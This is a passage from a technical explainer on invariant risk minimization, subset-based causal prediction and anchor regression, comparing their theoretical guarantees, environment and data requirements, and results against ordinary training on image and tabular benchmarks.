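### When IRM has the lowest worst case

The function side has optimality theorems of its own. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the inputs into stable variables and the rest. Their environments are all distributions that keep the distribution of Y given the stable variables, the same kind of family that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used. Toyota and Fukumizu assume continuous functions and squared loss, and require Phi(X) to leave the whole distribution of Y unchanged across environments. They prove that every exact solution of the IRM problem minimizes the OOD risk under four conditions:

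1. Every function that passes on the training environments passes on all environments that may occur.
2. The training data cover all possible values of the stable variables.
3. Phi has more outputs than there are stable variables.
4. The density of Y given the stable variables is continuous.

A similar theorem holds for classification with cross-entropy, but it replaces the fourth condition with the requirement that at least two outcomes be possible at every value of the stable variables.

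The last three conditions are mild, and a user can satisfy the third by making the network large enough. The first is the most restrictive, and it fails in the cancelling example, where X1 − X2 is invariant across the training environments but not once noise replaces X1. Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody has found general conditions on the training environments that guarantee the first condition in their setting, although such conditions exist for some linear models.

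The proof also shows that any function that passes on this whole family must depend on the stable variables alone, because the family is so large. If Phi(X) changed with some other variable while the stable ones stayed fixed, an environment could tie that variable to Y and change the relationship between Phi(X) and Y. Under the four conditions, IRM therefore returns the mean of Y given the stable variables, as a subset method would. The theorem is a guarantee for IRM, but it does not cover any case in which IRM improves on the best subset of the same columns.

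*When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives a condition, called controllability, that does allow for genuine combinations. A stable function h of the inputs satisfies it if, for every environment, the environments that may occur include a modified version in which the full input gives no more information about Y than h(X) does. The mean of Y given h(X) then has the lowest worst-case risk. This is close to the counterpart condition for the stable blanket, but h can be any function.

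Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would no longer help to identify it. If such pictures may occur, a predictor based on the animal's appearance is optimal. If every animal always appears in its natural habitat, the background always adds information, so ignoring it is a mistake. If the environments include complete darkness, even the animal's appearance has no stable relation to the label.

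Koyama and Yamaguchi also state when it is safe to choose the most informative stable function, as IRM does by minimizing training loss. Besides controllability, there must be one stable function from which all the others can be computed. No such function exists in Kamath and colleagues' example, where two variables are stable separately but not together, and IRM can pick the wrong variable.

### Shifts of limited size in known directions

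Anchor regression, which puts a weight γ on differences between environment means, makes its assumption about future shifts explicit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that its objective equals a worst-case error. This is because, in their linear model, the prediction error for any fixed coefficients is a weighted sum of the noise terms plus a sum of the shifts with the same weights.

1. The noise averages zero and is independent of the shifts, so the expected squared error is a noise part plus the square of the weighted shift.
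2. In training, the weighted shift has some average square. This is what the penalty measures.
3. The theorem allows every new shift for which no weighted sum, squared, exceeds γ times its average square in training.
4. The worst case over these shifts is therefore the noise part plus γ times the penalty, which is the objective of anchor regression.

In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the anchor moves X by +1 or −1. Least squares, which is anchor regression at γ = 1, is optimal for shifts in X of up to 1. At γ = 5 the guarantee extends to shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24), and this limit grows without bound as γ increases.

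The third step also fixes the directions in which shifts are allowed. If some weighted sum of the variables never shifted in training, its allowed shift is zero for every γ. In the cancelling example, X1 − X2 is such a sum. Anchor regression gives the pooled coefficients with γV in place of V, so its predictor approaches (X1 − X2)/3 as γ grows. With V = 1 and γ = 10, the coefficients are 0.344 and −0.313, and the error is at most 0.656 for shared shifts of up to 3.16. If X1 alone shifts by 3, the error is 1.71. Raising γ protects against larger shifts of both inputs together but not against a shift in X1 alone.

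Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study how much robustness is possible when new shifts do take unseen directions. Their model adds a shift to the inputs, and Y depends linearly on the inputs plus noise that may be correlated with them. The training data are then compatible with several models that disagree about the unseen directions. The paper therefore minimizes the worst case over all compatible models and all allowed shifts, and proves that existing robust methods fall short of this optimum. On gene-expression data, the existing methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from unseen environments.

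The cancelling example shows how strongly the compatible models can disagree. Suppose that Y is not a cause of X1 but an effect of both inputs:

Y = (X1 − X2)/3 + noise of variance 2/3

Suppose hidden common causes correlate this noise with the inputs by the right amount, and the environments shift both inputs by d as before. The training data then have exactly the same distribution as in the original example. But if the two shifts later differ by D, Y also moves by D/3. The predictor (X1 − X2)/3 keeps its error of 2/3, and now the constant predictor's error rises instead, to 1 + D²/9.

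This second model makes no sense for the scale, because a reading does not change an object's weight. We know this from how scales work, not from the readings.

### Together or separately

The choice between the two predictors therefore depends mainly on whether the inputs could shift separately at deployment. Training environments in which the inputs shift separately would show that X1 − X2 is unstable. Without such environments, the user has to judge what makes the inputs shift together.

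Sometimes the model itself keeps the shifts in their pattern. In another example from Kühne and colleagues, the environments directly shift only X2, and X3 is X2 plus noise. X3 − X2 therefore equals the noise in X3 however X2 changes, even if someone replaces X2 altogether. X1 is a·Y plus noise. Hidden common causes give the noise in X3 a covariance of 1/2 with Y, and the noise in X2 a covariance of 1/2 with the noise in X1. All noise variances are 1.

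| Predictor uses | Expected squared error | At a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {X1} | 1/(1 + a²) | 0.50 |
| {X2, X3} | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| X1 and X3 − X2 | 3/(3a² + 4) | 0.43 |

Both subsets are stable, but their union is not, because the information X1 and X2 together give about Y depends on the shift. A function can use X1 and the difference X3 − X2 without using X2 itself, so it has a lower error than either subset for every positive a. Here a subset method loses accuracy without gaining protection, as long as no environment changes the equation for X3.

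In the scale example, a single zero setting produces both shifts, so subtracting the empty reading makes sense. If different people recalibrate the scale between the two readings, the shifts can differ, so the size of D matters.

When people can choose the environment, their goals matter as well. Kühne and colleagues return to the cancelling example with d = −1 and let someone decide whether to leave X1 alone or replace it with independent noise. Someone who wants the function (X1 − X2)/3 to give a low average prediction would leave X1 alone, because the average is then 0, compared with 1/3 if they replace it. The function's error is then 2/3, lower than the constant's error of 1, even though the function has the higher worst-case error. Someone who wants a high average prediction would replace X1, and the function's error would be 4/3.

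## How many environments and how much data each criterion needs

In the cancelling example the two shifts were always equal, so a hundred more environments of the same kind would not have shown that X1 − X2 is unstable. Shifts are usually less regular, and each new environment then rules out some candidates. The number of environments a method needs depends on whether it searches subsets or combinations of variables. A method can tune a combination to whatever environments it has because combinations form a continuum, whereas subsets form a finite list fixed in advance.

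### Counting directions

Take a variant of the running example with several children. X1 has variance 1, and Y is X1 plus noise of variance 1. Y has k children Z1, …, Zk, and each equals Y plus noise of variance 1 plus a shift that depends on the environment. Write t_e for the list of the k shifts in environment e. A weighted sum b·Z then shifts by b·t_e. If the sum carries information about Y, its relation to Y is stable only if this shift is the same everywhere:

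b · (t_e − t_1) = 0 for every environment e

E environments give E − 1 equations for k weights. This leaves a space of at least k − E + 1 dimensions of weighted sums that look stable but are not. Ruling out all of them requires at least k + 1 environments.

Suppose k = 2 and the two training environments have shifts (0, 0) and (2, −1). The sum Z1 + 2·Z2 has no shift in either. Combined with X1, it gives the predictor

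0.357·X1 + 0.214·Z1 + 0.429·Z2

whose expected squared error is 0.357 in both environments, against 1 for X1 alone. IRM therefore prefers it. If a later environment shifts both children by 10, its error rises to about 41.7. A third training environment with shifts (1, 1) would have prevented this. It adds the equation b1 + b2 = 0 to the existing 2·b1 − b2 = 0, and only b = 0 satisfies both. IRM then returns X1.

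After the first two environments, a subset method rejects all six subsets that contain Z1 or Z2. It cannot choose the weights, because the regression on each subset determines them. With all three variables, the coefficients are 1/3 each, and the intercept differs by 1/3 between the environments. The method accepts an unstable subset if no environment disturbs any of its unstable variables, or if the shifts cancel under the regression's weights, as shifts of (2, −2) would. So two environments can be enough for a subset method, however large k is, if they disturb every unstable variable.

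*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* gives a coincidence of this kind with a single child of Y. X1 and the noise in Y each have variance 1/2, and X2 is s·Y plus noise of variance 1. The coefficient on X2 alone is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 at both s = 1/2 and s = 2, so a test that compares only coefficients accepts {X2} if these are the two training environments. The mean squared errors of X2 are 0.8 and 0.2, which average to 0.5. X1 has the same average error, so the training loss can't distinguish the two predictors. A third environment with any other value of s would change the coefficient on X2, and the test would then reject {X2}. A test that also compared error variances would reject it with only the first two environments.

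### The threshold for IRM

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a theorem about this count for classification. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1. The stable features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and the same variance in every environment. The k unstable features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² change with the environment e. The method receives a one-to-one function of all the features, with unlimited data from each environment.

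When that function is linear, the result depends on whether E exceeds k. If E > k, then apart from exceptional sets of environments, every linear Phi that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier on top uses only the stable features, and IRM returns the best predictor based on them. If E ≤ k and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some Phi satisfies the constraint, keeps k − E + 1 dimensions of the unstable features, and has a lower training loss than the best stable predictor, so IRM's solution is wrong.

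The construction is to find a direction in which the ratio of mean to variance is the same in every environment. For two Gaussian classes with opposite means, the best weight on a feature is twice that ratio, so it is also the same in every environment. Let two unstable features have variance 1 and class means ±(2, 0) in one environment and ±(0, 2) in the other. Neither the individual features nor the pair has a stable relation to y. But their sum has mean ±2 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is always 2, and it predicts the label correctly 92% of the time. In an environment with means ±(−2, 0), it is right 8% of the time. Adding a third training environment rules out the sum unless the two feature means there also add up to 2.

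Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, below the threshold, even a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the IRM constraint and make fewer training mistakes than the best stable predictor.

A simulation with three stable and six unstable features tested the threshold. On data like the training data, the stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the unstable ones 99.8%. With up to six environments, IRM and ordinary training did about equally well on such data, and both failed about equally badly when the unstable correlations were reversed. With seven or more, IRM did far better than ordinary training after the reversal.

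The theorem in the original IRM paper requires more environments, about d − r + d/r for d columns and a representation of rank r. With the simulation's nine features as columns and r = 3, that is nine environments instead of seven. If the same nine features reached the method as 1,000 mixed columns, the formula would give about 1,330, while the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues would still be seven. Even seven is a lot for such a small problem, and a photograph could have hundreds of unstable features. In slides for a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that with the right assumptions a number of environments proportional to √k, or even to log k, might be enough, but they leave this as an open question.

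### Far from the training environments

For nonlinear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that counting environments is the wrong idea altogether. They study the penalized form of IRM and construct a predictor that looks invariant in training:

1. Around each training mean, for both labels, draw a ball that holds nearly all the data from that environment.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the stable features alone.
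3. Outside the balls, predict from all the features, as ordinary training would.

The penalty is close to zero because the predictor is optimal inside the balls and hardly any training data lie outside. The few points outside slightly lower the training loss, so this predictor can have a lower objective value than the right one.

Their bounds can be illustrated with 100 unstable features of variance 1, where a data point typically lies about 10 from its mean. Balls of radius 14 miss at most about four training points in a million. If there are ten training environments and a new environment's mean is at least 44 away from every training mean and its mirror image, the predictor matches ordinary training on at least 99.95% of the new data. If the unstable correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

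This result proves that the objective does not distinguish the two predictors, but not that a neural network trained on it would find the bad one. Kamath and colleagues note that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that limiting the complexity of Phi might help. A method restricted to a stable subset could not build this predictor, because it uses the same variables everywhere, but its fitted function can still be inaccurate in regions without training data.

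Rosenfeld and colleagues also argue that ordinary training would do as well as IRM if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments. That is reasonable if "covered" includes environments in which the correlations reverse. The training environments in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST cover only part of that space. They contain all four possible inputs but no reversed correlation, and IRM relies on the digit while ordinary training relies on the color.

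### When two environments are enough

Kamath and colleagues explain why two environments can be enough in problems like that one. They describe each environment by a parameter θ, such as the color's error rate, and ask when a predictor that is invariant on the training values of θ is invariant on all of them. They show that it isn't enough for the distributions to change continuously with θ. In one continuous family they construct, some predictors that are invariant on every θ between 0 and 1/4 still fail outside that range, because the family changes direction there.

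Their positive result assumes that the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. The behavior of such a function on a small interval determines it everywhere. If the inputs and outcomes also take finitely many values, almost every choice of two or more environments identifies exactly the predictors that are invariant on the whole family. The argument runs as follows:

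1. For any group of input values, the mean of Y in that group is an analytic function of θ.
2. If this function is not constant, two values of θ chosen at random almost never give the same mean.
3. There are finitely many groups, so two random environments expose all the unstable ones at once.

The third step removes the disadvantage of functions. Three yes-or-no inputs give 8 subsets of variables and 255 non-empty groups of input values, a longer but still finite list, with no continuous weight to tune to the environments. Under IRMv1's scalar requirement, predictions can take any value, so the possibilities again form a continuum. Kamath and colleagues prove the corresponding result only for a set of training environments with positive volume, which contains infinitely many environments.

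The theorem assumes exact knowledge of each environment's distribution. With samples, the amount of data needed depends heavily on how different the two environments are. If the color's error rate is 10% in one environment and 20% in the other, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 200 images from each to detect the difference 80% of the time. If the rates are 20% and 21%, it needs about 25,000 from each.

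### Sampling noise and IRM

Sampling error can leave IRM's exact constraints with no useful solution. Kamath and colleagues take three two-bit environments in which the digit is wrong 25% of the time and the color 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. IRM selects the digit, both in its exact form and with the scalar requirement. They then change the rates slightly, as sampling would, so that the digit is wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time and the color 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%. Changes of half a percentage point are typical for samples of about 7,500 images. The best prediction from the digit is now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three environments, so no single predictor based on the digit is optimal in all of them. With the scalar requirement, the only remaining solution is to predict 0 for every input.

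IRMv1 can avoid this because it only penalizes violations. With a moderate λ it tolerates small differences, but if λ keeps growing while the data stay the same, it probably approaches the zero predictor as well. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ with the sample size at a suitable rate, but know of no principled way to choose it.

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) minimize the training loss over all predictors whose squared derivatives, averaged over environments, are at most a tolerance ε. They find that how much data this takes compared with ordinary training depends on what differs between environments.

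When the inputs vary across environments but the mean of Y given all the inputs stays the same, ordinary training already aims at the right function, so IRM and ordinary training need about the same amount of data. With a million candidate predictors and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on the data needed is about 4% higher for IRM, as long as its constraint is not the limiting factor.

When some inputs are effects of Y or share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training stays biased however much data it has. IRM comes within √ε of the right coefficients with an amount of data proportional to 1/ε², so under this bound halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. IRM's advantage here is that it approaches a better predictor. The theory does not show that it needs less data to reach the same predictor. The result also requires on the order of n environments for a linear model with n inputs,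 and on the order of n^p for a polynomial of degree p. A cubic relation with ten inputs would need on the order of 1,000 environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 images. In the first version, they colored the digits at random and then kept more of the images whose color matched the label, which leaves the mean of Y given the image unchanged. IRM and ordinary training did about equally well there. In the other three versions, color was an effect of the label, shared a cause with it, or both. IRM had lower test errors in all three, and ordinary training's errors stayed high even with more data. But in the version with only the shared cause, IRM was still wrong 45% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while ordinary training was wrong 70% of the time.

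### Sampling noise and subset tests

The same noise affects a subset method through its statistical test. ICP's guarantee depends on the test rejecting a stable subset only 5% of the time. Patel measured how often different tests wrongly reject the true parents of Y, using ten variables, five environments, a sample size of 2,000 and three kinds of equations for Y. The last two columns show how often each test correctly rejects an unstable set.

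| Test | Wrongly rejects the parents | Rejects a set missing a parent | Rejects the parents plus a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by fitted value | 49.3%, 50.0%, 24.0% | 98% | 81% |
| Generalized covariance measure | 100%, 100%, 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 6.0%, 2.0%, 16.0% | 100% | 86% |
| Flexible regression, groups by X_S | 6.7%, 6.0%, 8.7% | 100% | 28% |

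Strong interventions make invariance informative, but they also cause these errors. They move the environments into different regions of the input space, and a test that does not hold X_S exactly fixed can then falsely detect a change in the relation to Y. The test in the top row compares data points that have the same fitted value from a pooled regression, but their inputs can be quite different. The generalized covariance measure requires predicting the environment from X_S, and X_S almost determines the environment when the regions are far apart.

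Patel adopts the test in the bottom row, which groups data points with similar X_S and shuffles the environment labels within each group. It is nearly calibrated, but it accepts the parents plus a descendant 72% of the time. This does little harm to Patel's procedure, which tries small sets first and stops at the first one accepted, but it is a much bigger problem for a rule that takes the most predictive accepted subset.

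A test must be right on many sets of variables to identify the parents. In Patel's simulations with eight variables, the test was right on most individual sets at every sample size, but it accepted the parents and rejected every smaller set in 3 of 8 runs with 500 samples, 6 of 8 with 1,000 and 7 of 8 with 2,000. These rates are rough because there were only eight runs at each size.

Patel then tried 1,000 variables, four of them parents of Y, and used a screening step to keep ten. The test accepted about 25 of the 210 subsets of size four with 500 samples and about 4 with 2,000 samples, though at most one subset can be the true set of parents. With 2,000 samples, ICP with linear regressions reported no false causes but found only half of the true ones. A linear version of IRMv1 selected no parents at any sample size. This is roughly what one would expect from the counting argument with five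 environments and 1,000 variables.

### Searching without listing subsets

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* avoids both the separate tests and IRM's need for many environments. For a vector of coefficients b it minimizes

(average squared error) + γ · (sum over variables with b_j ≠ 0 of the squared means of X_j × error, averaged over environments)

The penalty applies to each selected variable separately, so positive and negative terms can't cancel. In the example with two children, the predictor that IRM preferred has means of 0.143 for Z1 × error and −0.071 for Z2 × error in the environment without shifts. Weighted by the coefficients, these means add up to zero, but the sum of their squares is positive.

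The paper proves that, for a large enough γ, the stable coefficients are the only minimum if every subset that contains a misleading variable has different least-squares coefficients in at least two environments. Two environments can be enough to meet this condition. Under good conditions, the estimation error shrinks as fast as in ordinary regression, so four times the data halves the error.

The less the environments differ, the larger γ has to be. Suppose 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand in one collection of photographs. A moderate γ is enough if both figures are 60% in the other collection, but if they are 89%, γ must be much larger and the method needs more data. In the example with one child, the required γ grows roughly with the square of (s1 + s2)/(s1 − s2), where s1 and s2 are the two values of s. Changing these values from 1 and 2 to 1.9 and 2 raises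 the required γ about 170-fold.

Because of the condition b_j ≠ 0, this minimization amounts to a search over subsets of variables. The paper suggests replacing each yes-or-no choice of whether to include a variable with a smooth random one, so that gradient descent can adjust it. In simulations this worked with 70 variables, which have about 10^21 subsets, but there is no proof that it finds the minimum.

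Gu and colleagues showed why a general proof is unlikely. They translated a logic puzzle called 3SAT into two covariance matrices. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements holds", and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Each assignment that solves the puzzle corresponds to one stable subset. Finding stable subsets stays hard even if the method requires equal distributions, if each variable correlates with only a few others, or if all unstable subsets are far from stable. Finding an approximate solution is also hard in general. In ordinary regression with many variables, fast methods such as the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, predict reasonably well even when they select the wrong variables. Gu and colleagues prove that no fast method is guaranteed to do the same for stable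 prediction, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Searching every subset is feasible with 20 variables, which have about a million subsets. For larger problems, Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that adds a penalty γ·w_j·|b_j| for each variable to the pooled squared error. The weight w_j is an upper bound on how much predictions differ between environments when the model includes variable j. The weights are computed in advance, and a second setting limits how much computing goes into them. With γ = 0 the result is pooled least squares. Under extra conditions on the variables, a large γ gives the stable coefficients even when little computing goes into the weights. Values in between keep some of the unstable variables' predictive power, which helps if the new environment resembles the old ones.

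IRM avoids searching through subsets one by one, but its optimization is unreliable. In the simulation with six unstable features, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that training often ended at the ordinary empirical risk minimization solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully. With exactly six environments, one too few, IRM sometimes found the stable predictor anyway. They suspect this happens because the better-scoring unstable solution is then a single point, which the optimizer can easily miss.

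## How both compare with ordinary training on real data

Requiring a predictor to meet either criterion cannot lower its training loss, and in the running example it raises the average training error from 15/16 to 15. The requirement helps only if a later change breaks a relation that ordinary training relied on. In the large comparisons on real data so far, it has mostly not improved on ordinary training.

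### Seven collections of images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, compared nine algorithms, including IRM, on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Each dataset contains images from several environments, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the held-out one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

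They also tried different ways of choosing the settings, because a user with no data from the new environment can't pick the ones that work best there. The table gives accuracy in the hidden environment, averaged over all seven collections and for Colored MNIST alone.

| Settings chosen with | Ordinary training, all | IRM, all | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
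| Spare images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A training environment left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of the methods tested for choosing settings. IRM's deficit in the top row comes mostly from DomainNet, where it reached 35.7% against 41.2% for ordinary training. On the other six collections, both average about 71%.

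The 52% on Colored MNIST is an average of three cases with very different accuracies. In two of them, the environment with reversed colors is among the training environments. Color then has little relation to the label in the pooled data, so a network learns the digit and should get about 75% right. In the third, that environment is hidden, and a network that follows color gets about 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53, close to the 52% observed. IRM has room to help only when the reversed environment is hidden, and it clearly helped only when the researchers used images from that environment to choose its settings.

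A larger penalty weight λ lowers accuracy on data like the training data, so choosing λ by that accuracy tends to select the small values at which IRMv1 behaves like ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

Their baseline was also stronger than most. They used a larger network than earlier studies, and they randomly cropped the training images, shifted their colors and turned a tenth of the images gray. They describe such changes as a way of removing features, and add that competing methods might also benefit from them. Someone who randomizes colors has already decided that color should not matter, whereas IRM is supposed to infer this kind of thing from the environments.

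Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in the six collections other than Colored MNIST, the environment changes which images appear but probably not how an image relates to its label. If so, ordinary training already targets the right function, and these collections test IRM on a problem it was not designed for.

### Sixteen prediction tasks about people

The columns of a table have meanings, so one can ask which of them are causes. Nastl and Hardt did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) for 16 yes-or-no tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contains natural environments, such as racial groups in the diabetes task.

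They sorted the columns by reading research on each outcome and asking a medical practitioner:

- **Causal** columns almost certainly affect the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue. For diabetes these are sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- **Arguably causal** columns include the causal ones and others that may well affect the outcome, even if the outcome also affects them. Obesity, diet and alcohol consumption belong here.
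- **Anti-causal** columns are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure and heart disease.

They then trained tree-based methods and neural networks on each group of columns and on all columns. They tuned every method with 50 trials and chose the settings by accuracy in the training environments.

In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every column were more accurate in the new environment than those that used only causal columns. More surprisingly, their accuracy fell no more between the old and new environments than that of the causal predictors, which are supposed to lose less. Adding columns that the outcome affects to the causal columns improved accuracy in new environments.

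Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference presentation, give accuracies in new environments for the same groups of columns:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the drop in performance comes from the strictest list. With boosted trees, models trained on the arguably causal columns do almost as well as models trained on all columns, and with a neural network they do slightly better. The strict lists are also very short, with 4 causal columns out of 25 in the diabetes task and 5 out of 7,491 in two hospital tasks, so the experiment partly compares few columns with many.

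IRM does badly in this table with every group of columns. Nastl and Hardt could run it on the eight tasks that have at least two large enough training environments. On those tasks, IRM and REx were typically no better than standard methods restricted to causal or arguably causal columns. ICP and the PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from tests of independence, either failed to run or chose columns that did no better than the arguably causal ones.

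*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that, for several of the columns labeled causal, the relation to the outcome changed between environments. Nastl and Hardt had not tested for this before listing a column as causal. The objection is fair if the target is the subset criterion, since an expert's list of causes need not pass it. ICP does test for stability, but its intersection rule is a poor way to choose inputs for prediction. Nastl and Hardt do not think they have refuted the theory. They conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in tables like these, and that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which those methods do better.

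### Shifts that leave the misleading correlation in place

Salaudeen and colleagues responded to this kind of result in 2025. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) summarizes them as arguing that many benchmarks favor ordinary training because the shifts in those benchmarks do not disrupt the misleading correlations it exploits.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which ordinary training can follow a shortcut. Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A stable input agrees with Y with probability (1 + γ)/2 in every environment. A second input, the shortcut, agrees with Y with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ depends on the environment. Li proves that if the average ρ in training exceeds γ, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights always makes the same prediction as the shortcut. If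 instead the stable input always equals Y, the shortcut still gets some weight, but never enough to cause a mistake.

The table uses Li's values γ = 0.55 and an average ρ of 0.80 in training.

| Environment | Accuracy of the shortcut | Accuracy of the stable input |
|---|---|---|
| Training, ρ = 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% |
| New, ρ = 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
| New, ρ = −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

The trained classifier is the same in every row. A benchmark whose new environments weaken the shortcut only to ρ = 0.70 will rank ordinary training first, and that ranking is correct for those environments. The stable input does better only when ρ is below 0.55.

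Salaudeen and colleagues' argument therefore weakens the benchmark evidence against IRM and subset methods, but it is not evidence for either. If most shifts in practice resemble the milder one, ordinary training is the sensible default.

It also doesn't explain why the causal columns lost at least as much accuracy as the full set in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks. In Li's model, the shortcut loses five points when ρ falls to 0.70 and the stable input loses nothing. Accuracy can drop because difficult cases become more common, but the relations between the causal columns and the outcomes also changed, which suggests that some causes are missing from the tables.

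### A stand-in for an unobserved cause

Zuo and Wang study a small model with a missing cause:

Y = C1 + C2 + noise

X = C1 − C2 + noise

C1, C2 and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The data contain C2 and X but not C1. Neither X nor Y causes the other, but X carries information about the missing cause, C1, because X + C2 equals C1 plus noise.

The best prediction from C2 alone is C2 itself. Its expected squared error is 2, which comes from C1 and the noise in Y. With X as well, the best guess of C1 is (X + C2)/2, so the prediction becomes (3·C2 + X)/2 and the error falls to 1.5. The table shows how these two predictors, fitted on undisturbed data, perform when something changes later.

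| Change after training | Error using C2 | Error using C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| The mean of C1 shifts by d | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| C2 gets extra noise of variance d² | 2 | 1.5 |
| X gets extra noise of variance d² | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |

Shifts in the missing cause make X more useful. At d = 2, the errors are 6 without X and 2.5 with it. Extra noise in C2 doesn't change the comparison, because the noise also reaches Y and X through their equations. X is harmful only when X itself is disturbed and d² is above 2. Zuo and Wang found the same pattern in simulations in which the training data already contained all three kinds of shift.

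Neither criterion works well on this model. If the training environments shift the mean of C1 by an amount m, the mean of Y given C2 is C2 + m, and the mean given both inputs is (3·C2 + X + m)/2. These means depend on m, as do the means given X alone or given nothing, so no subset is invariant.

Combining the inputs does not help. Take a weighted sum L = a·C2 + b·X:

1. The covariance of L with Y is a, and the variance of L is a² − 2ab + 3b², so the best coefficient on L is a/(a² − 2ab + 3b²).
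2. The shift moves Y by m and L by b·m. The relation is stable only if b times the coefficient equals 1.
3. That requires a² − 3ab + 3b² = 0, which has no real solution except a = b = 0.

A subset method that falls back on the average of Y then has a higher error than C2 alone in every environment, as Zuo and Wang note.

Adding X, which is not a cause, to a predictor that uses C2 halves the unstable part of the relation, from m to m/2. Reddy and colleagues reach a similar but more general conclusion. They attribute the disappointing results of invariance methods to changes in hidden common causes, and they show that adding informative non-causal variables can make the relation between the predictor's inputs and Y vary less across environments. This would explain why using all the columns lost no more accuracy than using only the causal ones in Nastl and Hardt's tasks, but it is hard to confirm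 because nobody recorded the missing causes.

### Choosing the variables again in each environment

If the value of X depends on the shift, one can try to find out which shift has occurred. Extra noise in X, for instance, raises the variance of X, and a user can see that without knowing any outcomes. Zuo and Wang turn this into a method:

1. Fit one predictor for each subset of the inputs on the pooled training data.
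2. Summarize the inputs of each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that maps this summary to the subset with the lowest error in that environment.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from the inputs alone and use the subset that the rule selects, or a weighted average of the subset predictors.

They tested the method on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather variables as inputs and each day as an environment. A second test used 2018 census data to predict the logarithm of a person's income from 590 columns, with each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico as an environment. There are too many subsets of 590 columns to list, so in this test the method learns a weight for each column instead. They also ran a more flexible method that lets every coefficient change with the summary. The table gives mean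 squared errors on days and states not used in training.

| Method | Bike rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all inputs | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| ICP | 47.44 | not run |
| Adaptive choice of inputs | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Adaptive coefficients | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

The adaptive choice lowered the error by about 4% for bike rentals and 0.4% for income, though the income gain is small compared with the variation between groups of states. ICP returned the empty set every time, so it predicted the average. Tuning anchor regression on the training days always gave γ = 1, which is least squares. On the bike data, no method with one fixed predictor did better than ordinary regression, and the improvement came from adapting.

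Adaptive coefficients performed best in both comparisons, but they are riskier. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of each state with a simpler fixed one, the error of adaptive coefficients rose to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of those of the training states. For Alaska, the method had an error of 24.1, compared with 0.89 for the adaptive choice of inputs and 0.78 for least squares.

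In the small model, extra noise in C1 and extra noise in X have exactly the same effect on the distribution of the two recorded inputs, but the first makes X more informative about Y and the second makes it less so. Any adaptation rule that uses only the inputs has to treat both cases alike, no matter how much data is available. The rule also can't learn when to drop X if no training environment disturbed X.

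### A stable subset in a light tunnel

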